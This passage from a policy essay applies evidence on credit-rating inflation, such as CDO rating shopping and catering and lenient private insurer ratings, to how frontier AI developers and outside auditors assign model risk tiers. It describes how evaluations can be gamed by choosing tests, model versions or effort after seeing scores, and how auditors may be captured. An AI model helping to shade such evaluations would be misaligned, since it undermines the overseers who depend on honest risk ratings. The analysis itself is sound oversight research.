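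The model also depends on the assumption that investors take published ratings at face value. If they treated every missing rating as bad news, issuers would have to publish all their ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp defend the assumption by pointing out that investors had mostly simple assets to learn from, and even a careful investor would have needed to see many complex assets to notice the bias. This defence is plausible for 2005 but harder to believe of professional investors today.

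More competition among agencies increases the bias in this model, or at best leaves it unchanged, because an extra agency gives the issuer one more rating to choose from. Compulsory disclosure would work in theory, but Skreta and Veldkamp expect issuers to get around it. An issuer who receives a poor shadow rating can alter the asset slightly, so that the rating no longer applies to the asset being sold. Regulators would also struggle to distinguish informal advice from a rating.

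### Raters who move toward their rivals

Raters keep their own standards under shopping but loosen them under catering. Publishing every rating would expose shopping, but it could make catered ratings look more reliable than they are, because raters whose standards have converged would seem to have reached the same result independently.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish shopping from catering using 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. If agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had merely shopped, a CDO with only one AAA rating would often have failed to get a second. CDOs rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should then have been safer. Investors apparently thought they were, since they accepted about 0.04 percentage points less interest on them. This saved the issuer of an average CDO about $1.5 million, three times the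 typical fee for a rating.

The CDOs that both agencies had rated did worse than those that only one had rated, which is the opposite of what pure shopping would produce. Griffin and colleagues counted "events of default", which include missed interest payments and failures of other tests set out in a CDO's contract. The odds of such an event were 72% lower for CDOs with one rating, or 63% lower after allowing for the interest rate investors had demanded at the start. But only 11% of the CDOs had a single rating, and issuers may have sought two ratings for their weaker deals, or for deals aimed at less sophisticated buyers.

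The better evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how much defaults would cluster differed by 57%. In the same model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth, yet the two agencies almost always gave AAA to the same tranches.

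Moody's and S&P reached agreement by adjusting their results toward those of the more lenient agency. When Moody's model supported an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P allowed a tranche about 7% larger than its own model supported. Moody's also adjusted toward S&P when S&P's assumptions were more lenient, but only half as far. As in Griffin and Tang's study, larger adjustments were followed by worse downgrades, this time at both agencies. S&P also made deeper cuts than Moody's to the CDOs whose assets it had originally thought riskier, as though it were returning to its first opinion.

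Shopping and catering are connected, because an agency has no reason to cater to a client that can't leave. Griffin and colleagues quote Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, who told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about refusing one questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings anyway.

Benmelech and Dlugosz, by contrast, found that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with a single rating, which is consistent with shopping. But they studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and their data on downgrades end in January 2008, before many of the worst ones. Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010, and their result held when they looked only at CDOs built from asset-backed securities. More than 80% of the tranches that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied also had two or three ratings, which leaves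 limited room for shopping. Catering therefore looks like the larger problem for CDOs.

### The dispute over Fitch

Issuers of ordinary American corporate bonds have little opportunity to shop for ratings. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all such bonds sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a poor rating by refusing to buy it. If more competition still pushes up ratings in this market, the agencies themselves must be changing their standards.

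*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tests this using Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn examined whether the two established agencies' ratings changed more in industries where Fitch's share had grown more.

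Becker and Milbourn found that company ratings rose with Fitch's market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up a notch. When they compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the increase was equivalent to about one company in nine moving up a notch.

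The ratings also became less accurate. They explained less of the difference in bond yields, and they were worse at separating companies that would default from those that wouldn't. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. These ratios are imprecise because defaults followed only about 1% of the ratings, fewer than 200 cases.

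Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is reputation: a new competitor reduces *V*, the future profits that an agency protects by being honest.

However, Fitch didn't grow at random across industries. If an industry became safer in ways that company accounts don't show, and Fitch gained customers there at the same time, higher ratings would be correct. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for instance by predicting each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share alone. But when Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved features of industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. They concluded that competition hadn't inflated ratings.

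Evidence from government credit ratings leaves it uncertain whether a new competitor makes existing raters more lenient. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, another agency, did. Shopping can produce favourable ratings either way, since it requires only a party that can choose among results.

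### Private ratings for insurers

Issuers have much more choice in private credit, the loans and bonds that companies place directly with investors. Many of these carry private letter ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer and certain investors. US life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bonds, according to a study reported by Institutional Investor.

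An insurer must hold capital against possible losses, and the amount depends partly on a designation from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that, for roughly 80% of insurers' fixed-income securities, the NAIC converts an agency's rating into a designation without review by its own analysts. A better rating therefore reduces both the capital the insurer must hold and the interest the borrower pays, so neither has much reason to question it.

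The NAIC compared its analysts' assessments of 109 securities with the private ratings that replaced them in 2023. About 97% of the securities got a better grade from the private agencies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that grades improved by an average of 2.74 notches, with an average of 3.01 at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones. Seventeen securities moved from speculative to investment grade.

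These figures are what one would expect from shopping, but they don't prove that the agencies were lenient. Owners had reason to seek private ratings only for securities that the NAIC's analysts had graded harshly, so even honest agencies would have given mostly better grades. The gap between large and small agencies suggests leniency more strongly, though they may not have rated similar securities. The comparison does show how much changing raters can affect a grade.

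The NAIC withdrew the study in August 2024, saying that people could misconstrue or misuse it. Fitch still relied on it in a later report on private ratings, and KBRA, a rival agency, accused Fitch of trying to win business by discrediting competitors. Fitch, which like KBRA had a commercial interest in the dispute, replied that studies from 2022 had similar findings.

In June 2026, Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School released a study with stronger evidence. Rosanes reports in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* that they found privately rated bonds were more likely to run into credit trouble than public bonds with the same rating. The study avoids the main weakness of the NAIC's comparison, which assumes that the regulator's analysts were right, by looking at what happened to the bonds. The researchers estimated that insurers might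 need up to $4.5 billion more capital, about 1% of their privately rated holdings.

In a reply KBRA published on 9 June, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) grant that the study raises important questions. But they argue, according to a summary by Private Equity Wire, that its main conclusions depend on assumptions that go beyond the data. Private and public bonds do differ in more than their ratings, so differences between borrowers could partly explain a higher rate of trouble. Even so, two comparisons with different weaknesses now support the same conclusion.

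Regulators have moved slowly. In August 2024 an NAIC committee adopted a procedure that lets NAIC staff refuse to accept a security's rating automatically if they think it is too optimistic (Mondaq, *NAIC committee adopts new procedures allowing discretion on rated securities*). It was due to start in January 2026, but KBRA reports a delay. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NAIC was planning further checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance.

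Since January 2024 the NAIC has also required most private ratings to come with a report explaining the reasons for them. The report helps NAIC analysts judge the rating an insurer submits, but it doesn't show whether the issuer approached other agencies first.

### A developer choosing among its own results

A developer that rates its own models can shop for a favourable rating without approaching another company. It decides which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to bring out dangerous abilities, which outsiders to invite, and what to publish. Each choice can be reasonable on its own, but a developer that has already seen the scores can choose the options that favour the rating it wants.

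Suppose a developer tests a model on three respectable sets of biology questions, and the results differ on whether it crosses a threshold. Every test has faults, so the developer's staff can find one in any of the three. If they look harder for faults in the tests that came out high, they will end up keeping the low result, and they may sincerely believe it came from the best test. Switching to another set of questions gives them more room to do this than repeating the same one, because repeated runs share most of their errors.

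Model versions raise the same problem that Skreta and Veldkamp saw with compulsory disclosure. A developer trains and adjusts a model many times before releasing it, so an unfavourable result may belong to a version that the public never gets. If the developer has since removed the dangerous ability, the lower tier is justified. If it has only tested successive versions until one scored below the threshold, it has selected a lucky measurement. Repeating the assessment on the final version with new questions would help distinguish these cases, because a lucky result shouldn't recur.

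The errors in the worked example were as likely to be too high as too low, but weak testing mostly lowers scores. A tester who tries ten methods and reports the best score therefore gets closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and is not shopping for a bad result. A developer who reports the average, or stops after a weak first attempt, is more likely to inflate the rating. High scores can still mislead, but a developer should require equally strong evidence to dismiss a high score as to dismiss a low one.

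Extra testing can also bias ratings towards low risk if only a high first result triggers it, as can happen with OpenAI's deep dives. In the worked example, suppose a low first result is final but a high one leads to a second test, which then decides the rating. The model that is really 1 unit above the threshold is now rated below it 29% of the time, up from 16%. A model 1 unit below the threshold is rated above it only 2.5% of the time, down from 16%. A real deep dive should be more accurate than the first round of tests, so it would wrongly clear fewer models than the second test in this example, but it can't correct a low first result that never triggers it.

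A developer could reverse this bias by moving a model up a tier whenever any credible assessment puts it over the threshold. With three independent assessors, a model 1 unit above the threshold would then be placed in the lower tier only 0.4% of the time, but a model 1 unit below would be placed in the higher tier 40% of the time. OpenAI's practice of sometimes treating a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out similarly favours the higher tier. The delay and expense of false alarms give the company a reason to apply the practice less strictly when it is in a hurry.

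Catering can also happen inside a company. If one team has already reported that a model is below the threshold, a second team with a higher result may revise its assumptions until the two results agree, much as S&P moved toward Moody's. The results would then appear to confirm each other. To detect this, an outsider would need the result each team reached before seeing the other's.

A developer that sets a pass mark in advance, as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds, cannot choose the mark after seeing the results. To rule out other choices after the fact, it would also have to fix the tests, the model version and the level of effort beforehand, and record every assessment it starts, including those it abandons.

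## Who assesses frontier models, who pays and who chooses

Most of the evidence behind a model's risk tier comes from the developer's own employees. Outsiders usually take part because the developer invites them. How far they can correct a generous rating depends on who chooses and pays them, what they are allowed to see, and who decides what they publish. Bond issuers also chose and paid their rating agencies, but other people could still read the issuers' accounts and form their own opinions, whereas nobody can test an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission.

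### Testing by invitation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and released products. When a developer shares more, it does so under an individually negotiated contract whose terms are rarely public. The developer can then heavily influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone else reads the result. A firm hired to test a model's hacking skills may do excellent work without learning that an earlier version scored higher, or that another firm reached a more worrying conclusion.

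These contractors supply evidence, but the developer decides the tier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can choose how much weight to give an outside result. Contractors therefore have less to sell than credit rating agencies did, though they still want the next contract.

The nonprofit METR is funded by donations. Its policy is to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted computing credits and free access to models. The policy removes the most direct financial reason to please a developer. But METR can't do its work without access to models, so a developer could still punish an unwelcome report by giving it less access next time.

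Government institutes have a similar weakness. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither needs developers' money. But both have tested models under agreements with the companies, and the British institute initially had no legal power to demand access to a model. Governments may also want to attract AI investment, which would give them a reason to avoid disputes with developers.

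| Assessor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted tester | Developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | METR's donors | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
| Reviewer under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | No rule in the policy | Reviewer, apart from confidential information |
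| Government institute | Government and developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement |

### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 the two leading American developers gave some assessors much more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR used its freedom to disagree in public within a week, when it published a review that criticised Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

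Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't make its examiners leave. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that even its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. METR's staff will depend on the goodwill of Anthropic employees every day and won't have a regulator's powers.

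OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter more here than in rating a ten-year bond, because a report published after the next model's release may no longer affect any decision.

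Using four assessors should make it harder for OpenAI to depend on one friendly opinion, but if they each study different things, each question still gets only one outside answer. The assessors also have interests of their own. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of AI models, had Anthropic as an investor in 2025. A competitor's investment might make an assessor too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, but readers should know about it either way.

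### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets unusually detailed rules for outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company says it will work toward regular public reviews, but its policy requires one only when two conditions are both met.

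The conditions are that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research, and that the public version omits so much that an outside reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are this serious.

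The first condition depends only on Anthropic's own conclusion about the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly rules out that a model has crossed it, Anthropic also has no duty to have an outsider check. A model that can help someone make biological weapons triggers the duty only if it also crosses the research threshold. The trust can still request an outside review of any Risk Report, although that review may be private.

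The conflict-of-interest rules bar a reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval.

The rule about income is looser. Anthropic wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, for example because they don't depend "entirely" on work with Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 70% of its income from frontier developers would pass that test. The banks that designed CDOs were valuable enough clients to influence bond-rating agencies, even though the agencies had plenty of others.

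Reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions. They may publicly criticise both the report and Anthropic's behaviour during the review if they keep confidential information secret. Anthropic can divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, so no reviewer needs to see the whole argument.

Anthropic's outside reviewers receive a report after executives have approved it, within a week of the board and trust receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment, so the company may act on the report's conclusions before it hears from them. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and trust see the report. About once a year it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but this doesn't cover whether its judgements were right.

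### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

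The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In early December the White House added dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to hire its external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then. The White House set no date for the auditors' findings.

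A company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and possibly before the committee meant to oversee the auditor has met. Management will therefore probably negotiate the scope of the audit.

Each company commits to hire an auditor, which leaves the choice with the company and, in the ordinary meaning of "hire", the bill too. The published commitments don't create a common fund or a body that assigns auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

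An auditor of controls may also never consider the tier. Suppose a developer's written procedure requires three tests and a committee meeting before it rates a model. The auditor can accurately report that all of this happened even if the tests were too easy and the committee interpreted the results generously. Desai warns that customers may mistake narrow findings for approval of the whole system.

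Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the independent audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its management, hires and oversees the auditor of its accounts. A simple improvement would be for the AI companies to give their new committees the same job for model auditors. The company would still pay, but the executives who wanted to release the model would no longer choose its auditor.

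### Licensed private certifiers

Several American lawmakers want to write outside verification into law. Under their proposals, the government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organizations, or IVOs, to check whether developers achieve them. The idea draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete to oversee companies. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a related version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

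*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares the main bills. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have made certification voluntary but given certified developers protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. Connecticut has enacted a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a developer in court but not fully protect it.

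Supporters argue that developers understand frontier models better than legislators do, and that fixed rules would soon be outdated. Private verifiers could hire better specialists, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

Weil, a law professor, thinks competition would do the opposite. Under these plans the developer would typically choose and pay its IVO, so IVOs would have reason to cater to developers, and developers could shop for a lenient one. Protection from lawsuits would make this worse by making the certificate more valuable. It would also give the developer less reason to reduce risks the certificate doesn't cover.

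The record of CDO ratings supports the view that ratings are lax when issuers pay for them, but the evidence from ordinary corporate bonds is much more mixed. It is fairer to predict that IVOs will be lenient when a case is hard to judge and the client is important, and both tend to be true of a frontier model close to a threshold.

Supporters' first reply is that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that certifies too easily. Weil answers that this requires officials who can second-guess difficult technical judgements and resist powerful companies. If the government had such people, it would have much less need for private verifiers.

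He overstates the difficulty. A regulator can check a sample of audits with far fewer experts than it would need to do them all, and the chance of being checked may make the other auditors more careful. American accounting provides some evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US, but some foreign governments have kept its inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

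The other reply is that assessors have a reputation to protect. Supporters cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil objects that a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so buyers care whether the mark is reliable. But much of the danger from a frontier model falls on people who never bought it. If an AI agent attacks a company's network, that company can't express a preference for safer models by choosing another product.

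### Making the insurer check

Weil draws a different lesson from UL. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they had to pay when electrical equipment burned down a building, so they wanted accurate tests. The laboratory built its authority while working for them. Weil proposes to recreate this arrangement by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

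An insurer also has reason to keep monitoring a developer after the first assessment, because its money remains at risk throughout the policy. It can require the developer to fix problems as a condition of further cover. A new frontier training run or the discovery of an unexpected ability would trigger a new assessment. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a developer is hard to evaluate, which would make secrecy expensive. Insurers needn't wait for decades of data, since they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before those industries had a long record of losses.

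Risk tiers, however, mainly concern disasters too large to insure. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million, because it never pays more than the limit. If better tests showed that the chance was one in 500, the expected damage would rise by $500 million and the insurer's expected payment by $10 million. A company that raises tens of billions of dollars would hardly notice the difference in its premium.

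Weil acknowledges that for extreme losses, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a serious reactor accident. Courts could also award punitive damages against developers after near misses.

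His best argument for insurance despite the limit is that the same precautions often reduce both ordinary and extreme harm. An insurer worried about a modest cyberattack will want the developer to contain and monitor its agents, which would also help against a much worse attack. The argument probably holds for cybersecurity, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where there may be few small, insurable incidents to learn from before a large one.

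The financial crisis also shows the danger of relying on an insurer's self-interest. AIG had its own capital at stake when it sold protection against losses on AAA-rated CDO tranches, yet it misjudged the risk so badly that the US government had to rescue it in September 2008. Weil himself says that bearing the risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient. An insurer that bears the risk has one less reason to flatter its client, but it can still accept the client's faulty model.

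### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paying auditors differently comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

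For about half the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Other technical teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

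Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look realistic and the factory would still pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only under the new one, where their income didn't depend on the factory. So the improvement didn't come from finding more honest or skilful people.

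The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the normal differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear a penalty once the regulator knew their true pollution levels.

This is stronger evidence than the bond studies because the experiment assigned factories to the new system at random. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if, say, developers accepted central payment but refused repeat tests. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a dangerous ability. Two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, and they can compare those readings with a numerical legal limit.

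Some of the evidence behind a tier can be checked by repeating the measurement, as a chimney reading can. A second team can run the same hacking test on the same version of a model and compare scores. Repeating a test can't settle in the same way whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help in making a weapon. The Gujarat method would therefore do more to keep test results honest than to keep the final judgement honest. That would still be useful, because a developer would find it harder to defend a favourable judgement that accurate results contradicted.

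Repeat tests also give an assessor more reason to protect its reputation. If an independent team repeats one assessment in five, an assessor that inflates ratings has a substantial chance of being exposed even if no catastrophe happens.

### Why regulators never assigned credit ratings

In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to take the choice of rating agency away from the issuers of structured securities. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have created a board to assign an agency to each new security. The issuer would still have paid, but it couldn't have rewarded a lenient agency with the next deal.

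The House and Senate weakened the plan when they negotiated the final Dodd-Frank Act. The act required the SEC to study the problem and then set up an assignment system if it found this necessary or appropriate, instead of creating the board. The SEC's staff published their *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion of the options. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013 but never wrote a rule to set up an assignment system.

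Opponents had raised practical objections that nobody fully answered. Investors might assume that an officially assigned rating was officially approved, and do even less checking of their own. An agency with guaranteed work might have less reason to improve. The board could address this by giving more work to better agencies, but it would need to measure their accuracy, and it can take several years for enough bonds to default to do that. The agencies and some issuers also disliked the plan, and because the law had left the decision to the SEC, the SEC's inaction was enough to defeat it.

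The SEC already had milder rules. Issuers of structured securities had to share the information they gave to the rating agency they hired with other agencies, so that those agencies could publish their own ratings. Few agencies did so, because nobody was paying them for the work. Similarly, if AI developers opened their records to every qualified assessor, few assessors might use them unless someone also paid for the work.

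So the failure of the Dodd-Frank plan isn't evidence that assignment wouldn't have worked, but it does show which questions an AI version would have to answer. An assigning body would need to tell good assessors from bad ones without waiting for a disaster, and repeat tests would let it do so.

### What different audits can establish

Even an assessor with no conflict of interest can be wrong if the developer controls all the information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rate the audit rather than the model's safety, so a dangerous model could receive an audit at the highest level.

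| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if the company's information is honest | Yes, as the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More private records and fewer unchecked statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for leading developers |
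| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions | The same across the company's systems and processes, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

The difference between the first two levels matters a good deal for rating inflation. An AAL-1 auditor may notice that a developer has misread a test, but will have trouble finding a test that the developer ran and did not report. An AAL-2 auditor who can read internal records and interview staff is more likely to find the unreported test. Neither auditor can rule out a determined effort to hide something. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next step for the most advanced developers.

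They also want each audit to list the conditions its conclusions depend on, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. To protect independence, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay.

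Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They stand to benefit from more auditing, though several of their proposals would also restrict their own conduct. Weil and Ball, whose approach Weil criticises, are both contributors too. The paper notes that its contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

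### When few assessors are competent

Few organisations have much experience of assessing frontier models in depth. METR alone now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Desai expects good audits to need specialists in how models behave and specialists in examining a company's controls and records. Few organisations have both, and six companies have promised to hire someone by the end of the year.

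The European Union's Code of Practice generally requires the developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators, but makes an exception if they search early enough and can't find anyone qualified. The exception is sensible, since a bad evaluation may be worse than none if people believe it. But a developer could also use it to avoid outside evaluation altogether by setting very high standards for who counts as qualified.

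A shortage of assessors protects their independence more when audits are compulsory. If a developer must have an audit and only three organisations can do it, each can be strict because it will easily find other work, whereas a developer whose audit is voluntary can let the contract end. But a strict legal duty to be audited also attracts new firms, which may compete by being lenient, as some of the smaller agencies may have done with private bond ratings.

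The threat to revoke a licence is weaker when there are few assessors. Connecticut can approve at most five IVOs. If it approved all five and later banned one, it would lose a fifth of its capacity, and the others might not have enough staff to take over the work. The accounting industry has had this problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large firms. In 2005, prosecutors agreed not to put KPMG on trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the fear of being left with three large firms had helped it. Fines, public criticism and bans on individual auditors are more credible threats because a regulator can use them without closing a firm.

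Random assignment still helps when the pool of assessors is small. Even with only two, a strict assessor wouldn't lose its next job to a lenient one, because the developer wouldn't choose between them. The developer also couldn't collect several opinions and use the most favourable. However, random assignment will sometimes send a cybersecurity specialist to judge a biology test. An assigning body could avoid this by drawing from a separate list for each subject, or by assigning a lead auditor who then hires specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for organisations that lack some of the skills.

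Strict conflict-of-interest rules can worsen the shortage of assessors. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models have worked at a frontier developer, and some own shares in one. A long waiting period would exclude them while their knowledge was most up to date. It may be better to bar them from assessing their former employer but let them assess its competitors, although that also creates conflicts of interest.

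Repeat tests need only a few more experts, because repeating a fifth of the tests adds at most about a fifth to the testing work. A government institute could do this without becoming the main assessor for every model. It would need the same model version and level of access as the original assessor, which developers would have to grant in advance.

Central payment needs no extra experts. Each developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue or computing power, much as listed companies pay for the PCAOB, and the fund could give assessors contracts of several years. A developer could also agree never to end an assessor's access mid-contract, and to publish a list of every outside assessment it commissions, including those it stops early. These measures would stop a competent assessor from losing money by reporting that a model belongs in a higher tier, though they would not make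 a weak assessor competent. The six companies could write most of them into the contracts they have promised to sign by 31 December.

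## How the number and wording of thresholds affect ratings

Even an assessor with no reason to please the developer has to use the developer's scale. When a scale has few tiers and obligations rise sharply at each threshold, a small change in judgement near a threshold can save the developer a lot of money, and vague wording makes that change easy to defend.

### A few large steps or many small ones

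Suppose safeguards cost a developer nothing for a model below 50 on a 100-point danger scale and $100 million for a model at 50 or above. A developer whose model's true score is 51 can save $100 million by understating the danger by two points. If ten evenly spaced thresholds each added $10 million instead, the same understatement would save only $10 million. In the terms used earlier for rating agencies, the gain from inflating, *g*, is smaller, while the expected cost of exposure, *p* × *V*, is about the same. If that expected cost is $30 million, inflating is profitable on the first scale but not on the second.

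Adding thresholds also puts more models just above one. If models are spread evenly along the scale, about 2% are less than two points above a threshold when there is only one, compared with 20% when there are ten. If the expected cost of exposure were only $5 million, the developers of all these models would gain by shading. The finer scale would then produce ten times as many inflated ratings, each about a tenth as serious. Extra tiers therefore work best when developers face at least a moderate chance of getting caught.

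Carmakers respond to steps like these. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, studied the American tax on cars with poor fuel economy and the fuel-economy labels on new cars, both of which change in steps. Manufacturers adjusted some cars slightly, so more than expected ended up just on the favourable side of a step. An AI developer could similarly make a model slightly worse at hacking. This would reduce risk, but only slightly for such a large saving.

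In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the requirements added at each tier vary by area. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls. A High rating in biology also requires safeguards against misuse, and one in cybersecurity requires both of these plus safeguards against misalignment before the company uses the model widely itself. OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical in every area, so self-improvement has the smallest increase in requirements at High and probably the largest at Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that only cybersecurity triggers the safeguards against misalignment. Rating a model too low in cybersecurity could therefore remove more protection than rating it too low in another area.

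OpenAI makes the steps between tiers slightly less abrupt by promising to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more measurable thresholds, with lighter obligations, below its threshold for automated research, but it hasn't yet added them.

### Why raters use so few grades

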